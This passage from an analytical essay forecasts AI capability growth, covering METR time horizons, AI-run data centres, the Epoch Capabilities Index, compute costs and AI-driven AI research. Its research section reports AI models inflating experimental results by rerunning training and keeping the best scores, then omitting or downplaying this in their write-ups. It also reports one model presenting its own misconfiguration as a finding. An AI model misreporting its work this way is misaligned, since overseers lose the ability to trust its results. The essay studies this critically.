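| GPT-6 Astra, if *b* is 0.8 | 40 hours | 7 hours | 0.8 | 8 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra, if *b* is 0.6 | 40 hours | 4 hours | 0.6 | 1 minute |

Taken literally, the table implies that Opus 4.6 was less reliable on short tasks than GPT-5, which is hard to believe. METR attributes this to models occasionally failing very easy tasks. The formula gives such failures almost no probability, so fitting them makes the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. In the experiment, removing those failures makes the implied 99% horizon more than ten times as long.

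METR doesn't report 99% horizons. In its note on limitations, it estimates that measuring one would take about 300 very varied tasks in each band of task length, more than the whole test had in January. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to time people doing them. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at about the same rate, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, since both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve.

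Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives another reason to distrust the extrapolation. The two Berkeley statisticians reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. They found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that goes from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks has therefore made a much smaller advance than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If difficulty is similarly flat over this range at 99% reliability, a model that reached 99% on two-minute tasks might soon reach it on half-hour tasks.

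### Diagnosing faults and avoiding slips

Most of the work of keeping a data centre running for ten years consists of separate jobs, so it isn't a ten-year task in METR's sense. The relevant measures for each job are how long it takes an expert and how much harm a failure does. The times in this table are rough guesses.

| Job | Expert's time | Cost of a failure | How soon the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
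| Find out why backup power did not start | 1 to 2 hours | The hall stays dark | At once |
| Trace a link fault that comes and goes | Hours, over several visits | Another visit | Days |
| Find out why a chip-making machine has drifted | Days or weeks | Spoiled wafers | Days to months |
| Identify the right cable before unplugging it | Seconds | A working link goes down | At once |
| Decide whether a breaker is safe to close | Minutes | Damage that may be permanent | Too late to undo |

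The first three jobs are long diagnostic tasks, and an agent that succeeded at them nine times in ten would be very useful. The last two are short, but the agent must almost never fail at them, because a site repeats such jobs very often or because a failure would do serious harm.

The response to the London power failure in October 2026 is an example of diagnosis. Staff got power back to the halls 87 minutes after the cable fault. On GPT-6 Astra's assumed curves, an agent would succeed at an 87-minute task 88 to 93% of the time. But the staff knew the site, and if a newcomer would have needed ten times as long, the agent's chance of success would fall to roughly two in three.

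Suppose, as in the earlier estimate, that a site has a fault of this kind once every two years on average, and that it has motors to carry out the agent's decisions. If nobody fixes these faults, the site has an 8% chance of lasting five years. An agent that fixed two-thirds of them would raise that chance to 43%, and one that fixed 90% would raise it to 78%. So even an agent that is far from perfect could make a site last much longer. This assumes that skill at self-contained software tasks carries over to power systems, which METR's tests don't cover.

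The quick decisions must be much more reliable. For a site with 37 hands-on repairs a day to need a person only once a month, no more than one repair in 1,110 can fail. On GPT-6 Astra's assumed curves, an agent is that reliable only on tasks that take a person no more than 1 to 22 seconds, depending on the curve. Choosing the right port might be just short enough. In practice, a designer would use simple fixed rules or a barcode on each port for many of these decisions, and leave the agent the cases that the rules don't cover.

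Agents can also retry, but this doesn't help with tasks they always fail. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate would be 50% after one attempt and 66% after seven, and further attempts could never raise it above 67%. By comparison, seven independent attempts with a 50% chance each would succeed at least once 99% of the time. Retrying also requires a way to tell that the first attempt failed, and a failure that did no lasting damage. Both conditions are usually met when reseating a transceiver, but not when an agent closes the wrong breaker.

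Checking before acting can protect against irreversible mistakes. If an agent chooses the wrong action 10% of the time and a second system catches nine in ten of those errors, only 1% of actions are wrong and uncaught. This tenfold cut equals 3.3 halvings of the error rate, or about a year of progress if the rate halves every 3.6 months. But the benefit depends on the checker making different mistakes from the agent. Two copies of one AI model could fail together, as London's two generator controllers did. An independent voltage sensor in the hall might be a better check than a second agent, and it would be cheaper.

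### Objections to the measurements

The most common criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of an organisation and have answers that a program can score. AI companies train their models on tasks of this kind. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks alike. METR has since found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

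METR has also found exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. A critic in Transformer replied that those tests share many of the same flaws, including guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and that AI companies aggressively train for all of them. Agreement between the tests is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The evidence fits a large, lasting gap between AI performance on tidy tasks and on real work better than a stalled trend on real work. If real upkeep tasks were consistently ten times harder than their length suggests, the gap would delay the date by about a year.

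Others object that a few long tasks carry too much weight. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original test had very few tasks between two and four hours long, many of them computer security contests, so a company could raise its score by training on such contests. In METR's March analysis, leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspected that the model was simply good at the kind of optimisation problem they contain. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* replied that many different curves still give an exponential trend, which supports the growth rate but not the figure for any one model.

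How long the tasks take people is uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of four. It had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January version. METR has probably overestimated the length of many tasks it lists as longest, since overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

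In a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less robust. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Even that factor is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress. Whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, the doubling time itself could be wrong.

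*How to game the METR plot* and ErnestScribbler question how METR measures the horizon. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* questions whether a fixed success rate is the right standard, because people also fail more often on long tasks. In the 2025 data, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at one large group of tasks, although METR notes that they often failed for irrelevant reasons. Comparing agents with people makes AI progress look faster than METR's chart does. The comparison is a fair way to judge when AI will match human programmers. It matters less for an unattended data centre, where a failed repair does as much harm whether or not a person would also have failed.

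### What could bend the trend

Past data isn't enough to determine how the trend will continue. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable growth curves to the January data. All four matched the data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

One reason to expect faster growth is that AI now helps to develop its successors. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times). Another reason is that agents may be able to complete very long tasks without very long time horizons. Cotra observes that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but teams routinely divide a year-long project into pieces of a few weeks. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some could manage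 the project while others did the pieces. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months, but that it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

The trend could also slow. Companies may exhaust the gains from reinforcement learning on computer-checkable work before they find an equally good method for other work. They also have limited money and can't keep raising the share of their computing power that they use for this training. Physical work gives slower feedback than software does. An agent can run a failing program a hundred times in an hour, but an intermittent network link may take days to fail again. A model trained mainly on fast feedback might keep improving at software but learn to diagnose such faults much more slowly.

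## General ability and the price of running AI

Running a data centre involves reading drawings, writing to suppliers, weighing costs and noticing outdated procedures, as well as tracing faults. METR's time horizons cover little of this because they are based mainly on programming tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many kinds of test in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

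### One scale from many benchmarks

Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years. Early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%, so two models released years apart may have no useful test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, fits a single scale to all the scores at once. The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different papers, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*:

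expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the steepness, *α*, is 1, a model one unit below the difficulty scores 27% and a model two units above it scores 88%, so the second is three units stronger. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce the known scores. Epoch can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

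Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 points on the published scale, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has matched it (Mowshowitz, 2026, in *AI #195*). The best score rose by about 17 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and by about 19 a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

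Gaps of two or three points mean little because Epoch updates the index as results come in. The earlier GPT-6 Astra, for example, has appeared at both 166 and 169. A model's scores also vary by field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra had 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering when its overall score was 166.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, a set of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well they predicted later models. Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models,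 which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that progress may have sped up less on work whose results are harder to check. WeirdML is weak evidence either way because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

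The blogger nostalgebraist found in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the speed-up came at different times in different companies. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later and got the same one-off boost. If so, the recent surge is a poor reason to expect the pace to double again next year.

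### Why the distance cannot be read off the scale

Nobody knows what score a model would need to maintain a data centre, so the rise of 19 points a year can't be used to predict when one will be able to. If the required score were 200, the remaining 26 points would take 16 months at that rate. A more basic problem is that the steps on the scale may not be equal. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise in temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C, but going from 130 to 150 points may not be the same gain in ability as going from 150 to 170.

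The S-shaped curve in the formula determines how large each step is, and Epoch chose that curve by convention. With it, the step from a score of 88% to one of 99.9% is 2.5 times as large as the step from 50% to 88%. With the cumulative bell curve, which looks almost the same on a graph, it would be only 1.6 times as large. The two curves differ most at very high scores, the range in which an unattended site would have to operate.

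Part of the acceleration may also come from the choice of benchmarks. People design new tests to distinguish between current models, and many of the tests added since 2024 measure reasoning, which the new models are best at. Time horizons have the same problem, because difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks.

The objection doesn't change how the models rank. A model with 174 points is very probably better at most of these tests than one with 150. The index is also still useful for predicting scores on a particular test, and Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark. If someone built a benchmark from real data-centre faults, the same method could predict how a future model would do on it. Tests with a natural pass mark, such as whether an employer accepts a piece of work, avoid the problem.

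### Epoch's test on its own office work

Epoch has built such a test from 11 tasks like those its staff do. They cover graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. In October 2026 it gave them to six leading models. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received background information, a workspace and a Google account, which is roughly what a new employee would get. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

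Epoch graded the results against the requirements it sets for its staff. The two best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November 2026, Kelly Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, and none met the standard for an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

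Models that score 65% may have met the easier requirements, so they may be less than 65% of the way to meeting them all. If a job had ten requirements and a model met each one 65% of the time, independently, it would meet all ten about once in 75 attempts. To meet all ten half the time, it would have to meet each one about 93% of the time. Its failure rate on each requirement would have to fall from 35% to about 7%, which is a little over two halvings. Those halvings may be slow, because the last requirements are probably the hardest.

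The models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in Epoch's style and given many examples, but it crammed in too much information. A human designer made a simple chart. GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

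AI is getting better at this kind of work, though. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Scores have also risen on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. When the index came out, the best agent matched the paid professional on 2.5% of projects. Fable 5 does so on 15.8%, partly because of better software around the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score on this benchmark would not mean that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are too self-contained.

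The instructions for running a site are less complete than those in a benchmark. For example, a drawing may show a valve where it was before a contractor moved it, an alarm may have a label that only its installer understands, and nobody may have written down which customer to disconnect first when power is short. An agent that repeated Astra's mistake might set up a battery test incorrectly and then replace a room full of good batteries. A colleague at Epoch would have caught the error, but an agent at an unattended site might not discover it until spares ran low.

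An operator can fill many of these gaps in advance with corrected drawings, clear labels, written priorities and rehearsals of likely faults. Each of these makes open-ended work more well-defined, and models do better at well-defined work. But the records go out of date whenever something changes, so the agents would have to update them themselves.

AI models also make mistakes on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading AI companies on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96 to 98% correctly in a single attempt. Their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and closely related questions. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models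 more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. A data centre should therefore give its AI agent direct sensor readings rather than photographs of dials wherever it can.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

Future models will depend on how much computing power, data and money companies can put into them, and on better methods. According to Bogaart and colleagues, new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Chips also improve. If they do 40% more computing per dollar and per unit of electricity each year, spending and electricity use would both have to grow about 1.8-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4) to sustain that growth.

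Money may run short first. At that rate, spending would grow from $725 billion a year now to about $4.1 trillion after three years, or roughly 3% of the world's economic output. *Nasdaq falls 2.9% as AI buildout risk shifts to suppliers* (Linford, 2026) reports that Amazon's capital spending already exceeded $77 billion in one quarter, more than twice its cash flow. Companies can borrow to cover such a gap for a while. For the trend to continue into 2029, AI would have to earn its owners trillions of dollars a year, or investors would have to remain convinced that it soon will.

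Electricity will probably slow the trend a little later, by about 2030, though much sooner in some places. If AI uses 1% of the world's electricity today, which is a guess, growth of 1.8-fold a year would take that to about 10% after four years, far above the International Energy Agency's forecast for all data centres in 2030.

Local opposition could make it sooner still. In November 2026, American voters passed about 38 of 44 proposed limits on data centres, according to unofficial returns, and Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect 45% of planned US capacity (Linford, 2026, *AI data center limits pass as voters reshape the buildout*). Many of those projects could move elsewhere, but the move would delay them. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States.

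Chip supply until about 2029 depends mostly on factories that already exist or are under construction, because a new one takes three to four years to reach full output. But in the short run, chipmakers can move capacity from other products to AI chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped in those chips in a single quarter.

Epoch estimated in 2024 that AI developers would run out of new public human writing to train on between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning needs less human writing, because a model can generate its own practice wherever a program can check the result. Serious data-centre faults are rare, so real examples of them are also scarce. If each site has one every two years, a company with 100 sites collects only 50 examples a year and would have to simulate most of the faults its agents practise on.

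Improvements in AI methods have no obvious limit and are the hardest input to forecast. The best public evidence on how fast methods have improved recently comes from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Language models first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The *loss*, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly they predict. It is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens in a text the model has never seen, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

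*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI's chief scientist on 22 November 2026, reports the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on some of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

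Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to that range would take five or six months at the new rate, but about three to four years at the old one.

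The two lines fit the data well, but there is a fairly ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, it applied two years of accumulated research at once and had plenty of spare computing power. The scores support the first part of this, since GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes. If gw is right, the fast rate will last only until OpenAI has used up the backlog of research. The measurement is also easy to get wrong, because OpenAI used only a small amount of text and its models have not all divided text into tokens in the same way.

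A sevenfold faster fall in loss does not make general ability grow seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on the ECI, a measure of general ability, and GPT-4o scored 127, mostly because of reinforcement learning. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that the ECI rises about half as fast at a fixed loss as it does at the open-weight frontier. This suggests that roughly half of their progress comes from improvements after pretraining.

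METR has proposed another reason why the loss broke its trend when the ECI did not. Its hypothesis is that models differ in how much they gain from writing a longer answer, and that loss does not capture this (Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)).

Companies might also slow down on purpose. Pachocki published the record because he wants developers to agree on limits on loss, and to cross each limit only once they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with his company's curve and a list of drawbacks, including that a limit on loss would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. If Ivanov's estimate also holds for the leading closed models, such a limit could at most halve the pace.

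### What an AI supervisor would cost

The price of a given level of AI ability is falling very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, from September 2026, Epoch estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. At 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months, so the rate evidently varies a great deal between tests.

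The price of the best model hardly follows this trend. Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output in June 2026, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. Five months later, Fable 5.2 cost $8 and $40, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). At that rate, the price would fall only about 1.7-fold a year. The price of reaching a fixed score falls because smaller models reach it and many companies compete to offer them. At the frontier there are few competitors, and each new model uses as much computing power as its developer can afford.

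The analyst firm Signal65 calculated that $100 buys 41 correct office tasks with Fable 5.1, or $2.44 each, and 1,295 with Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, or 8 cents each. Signal65 describes the extra cost as the price of avoiding the last seven failures per hundred tasks. If that is the gap between these two models, each failure avoided costs about $34. Many businesses would not pay this, and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already can't justify the cost of Fable 5.2. A data centre operator would gladly pay $34 to avoid a failure that took a data hall offline.

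Suppose an AI supervisor reads 5,000 tokens of logs and sensor readings and writes 200 tokens every minute, day and night. It also investigates 40 faults a day, reading a million tokens and writing 20,000 for each. These amounts are guesses. The table gives the yearly cost at Fable 5.2's prices, followed by two projections that continue the trend for two years.

| Work | Now | End of 2028, same ability | End of 2028, best model |
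|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the site | $25,000 | $150 | $8,600 |
| Investigating faults | $128,000 | $760 | $44,000 |
| Total | $154,000 | $910 | $53,000 |

Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes nearly five employees, who would cost about $500,000 a year at $100,000 each. The AI supervisor is already cheaper, if it can do the job. Even if it needed ten times as many tokens, it would cost $1.5 million a year, or about 2% of the electricity bill of a 150-megawatt site that pays $60 per megawatt-hour. The price of AI is therefore not the reason data centres still employ people. Further price falls would mainly let operators add checks, such as having models from three companies approve every irreversible action.

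The supervisor also needs power. If it ran only in the halls it was watching, it would have gone down with them in London. An operator could run it at another site, but then a cut network cable would leave the building without supervision. A small model such as Qwen3.8-27B fits on a single AI chip, so a server with its own batteries could keep one running on site to handle the first hours of an emergency until the connection came back.

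## How much of AI research AI can do

The forecasts so far take the pace of AI progress as given. If AI does more of the research, progress will speed up in everything that depends on software, including the control of robots. For example, four doublings at eight months each take 32 months, but only 16 if research runs twice as fast.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code), running them, and analysing the results. Agents are already good at coding and running experiments, but much worse at choosing what to investigate and judging what they have found.

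### Coding and running experiments

AI writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's engineers add to the company's shared codebase. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, so the speedup doubled about four times in 11 months. This trend can't continue for long, because every program has a fastest possible version.

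Agents can also train other models, though less well. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that the score on PostTrainBench, which tests this, rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Opus 4.6 in about six months.

At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher who runs them has risen since January 2025 and reached a record in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's staff used its coding agent more over that period, but they also had more computing power, so the increase can't be attributed to the agent alone.

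### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of whether AI can carry out a whole research project. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Each model had to invent a method for improving a language model after pretraining, and the method had to beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

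The human method comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). A model attempts a problem and gets feedback, such as an error message. It then rereads its attempt alongside the feedback and recalculates how likely each token should have been. Training moves the model towards these revised probabilities.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after equal training time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

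Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which Fable 5 described in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The best of ten equally good runs scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their true mean, so a useless method can appear to work. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. A person therefore had to check everything, which offsets part of the time saved.

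Epoch then tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the human paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the human method, but it still scored lower than that method. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but stopped after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

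The comparison is harsh on the AI in one respect, because the human method is one success from a large field. Most human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would presumably not have found it either. A fairer test would give several human teams the same task and budget.

### Choosing questions and judging results

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, compared agents with particular people. They gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and thousands of dollars for each project. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect a change in the kind of data a model receives. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), giving one a 2 and the other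 a 1.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found the cause and fixed it. An AI supervisor in a data centre would have to handle this sort of fault.

Their research decisions were much worse. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, some of them close to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of changing the research.

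The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human reviewers, but they listed the fatal ones among numerous minor complaints, and the agents treated all the complaints as about equally important. If AI reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use them to train agents to do better research. This test can't show whether they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

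Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and different agent software, and saw similar failures. A commenter on AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* suggested that the software around the model might still cause much of the bad budgeting and early stopping. If so, developers could fix those faults without a better model. Companies have also released stronger models since these experiments.

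Other evidence on judgement is mixed. METR's researchers judged that none of the AI-designed tests in their November update were useful. METR's *Notes* also report that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. But Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts. Choosing between two finished proposals is easier than writing a good one, but being able to choose well would still help a company with thousands of proposals from agents.

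### How much faster people work with AI

People still direct the research, so for now the speed-up depends mostly on how much AI helps them. This is hard to measure. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced open-source programmers to use AI on each task. They took about 20% longer with AI, but thought it had made them about 20% faster.

METR started a larger trial that August, but many programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken. Becker, Rush and colleagues concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the results were unreliable and probably too low.

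METR's pilot from November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, avoids the first problem by giving everybody AI. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast, though only about four months separated the two models. But this was a single task with an easily timed result, the kind of task AI does best. The figure also compares one model with another, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

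For that comparison, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's report that its engineers now merge eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not helped with the other half. In a standard economic model, their output then rises by

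8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

AI may use more lines of code than a person to do the same thing. A shaky estimate from the 2025 trial is that it uses 1.83 times as many. If that is right, the true increase in code is 4.4-fold and the gain in output is about twofold. Some of the extra code also has little value, such as a web page for viewing a project's tasks that nobody would have written by hand. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

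In March 2026, Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate of their own productivity gain, with a median of four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools if its technical staff could do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Redwood's author thinks this is very unlikely. Given the results of the 2025 trial, it would be rash to trust people's own estimates over Kwa's.

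### METR's study of Anthropic

Speeding up researchers doesn't necessarily speed up model improvement by the same amount. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at the models themselves. A METR team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data.

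Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's results. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Different choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

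METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, and if the pace has risen to only 1.4 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. This is consistent with nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic got a one-off boost from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning late.

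Outsiders can't check the central estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The study is still the best available, because no other published assessment had this much access, and it fits the experiments above. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

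*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR's reviewers also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

A trend from 2026, such as METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, already reflects AI's help in developing the models behind it. Halving the doubling time because AI has doubled the pace of research would count that help twice. Only a further speed-up would shorten the doubling time.

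### The feedback loop and its limits

Better AI speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better AI. Whether this loop keeps accelerating or fades depends on the work that AI can't speed up, on computing power, and on how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 of them instant. The other ten days remain, so the project goes ten times as fast and can never go faster until AI speeds up those ten days too. This is Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, then

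overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

If the 90 days of work go ten times as fast instead of becoming instant, the whole project goes only 5.3 times as fast. AI as Normal Technology uses this law to argue that even a hundredfold speed-up of some research tasks may do little to speed up overall progress.

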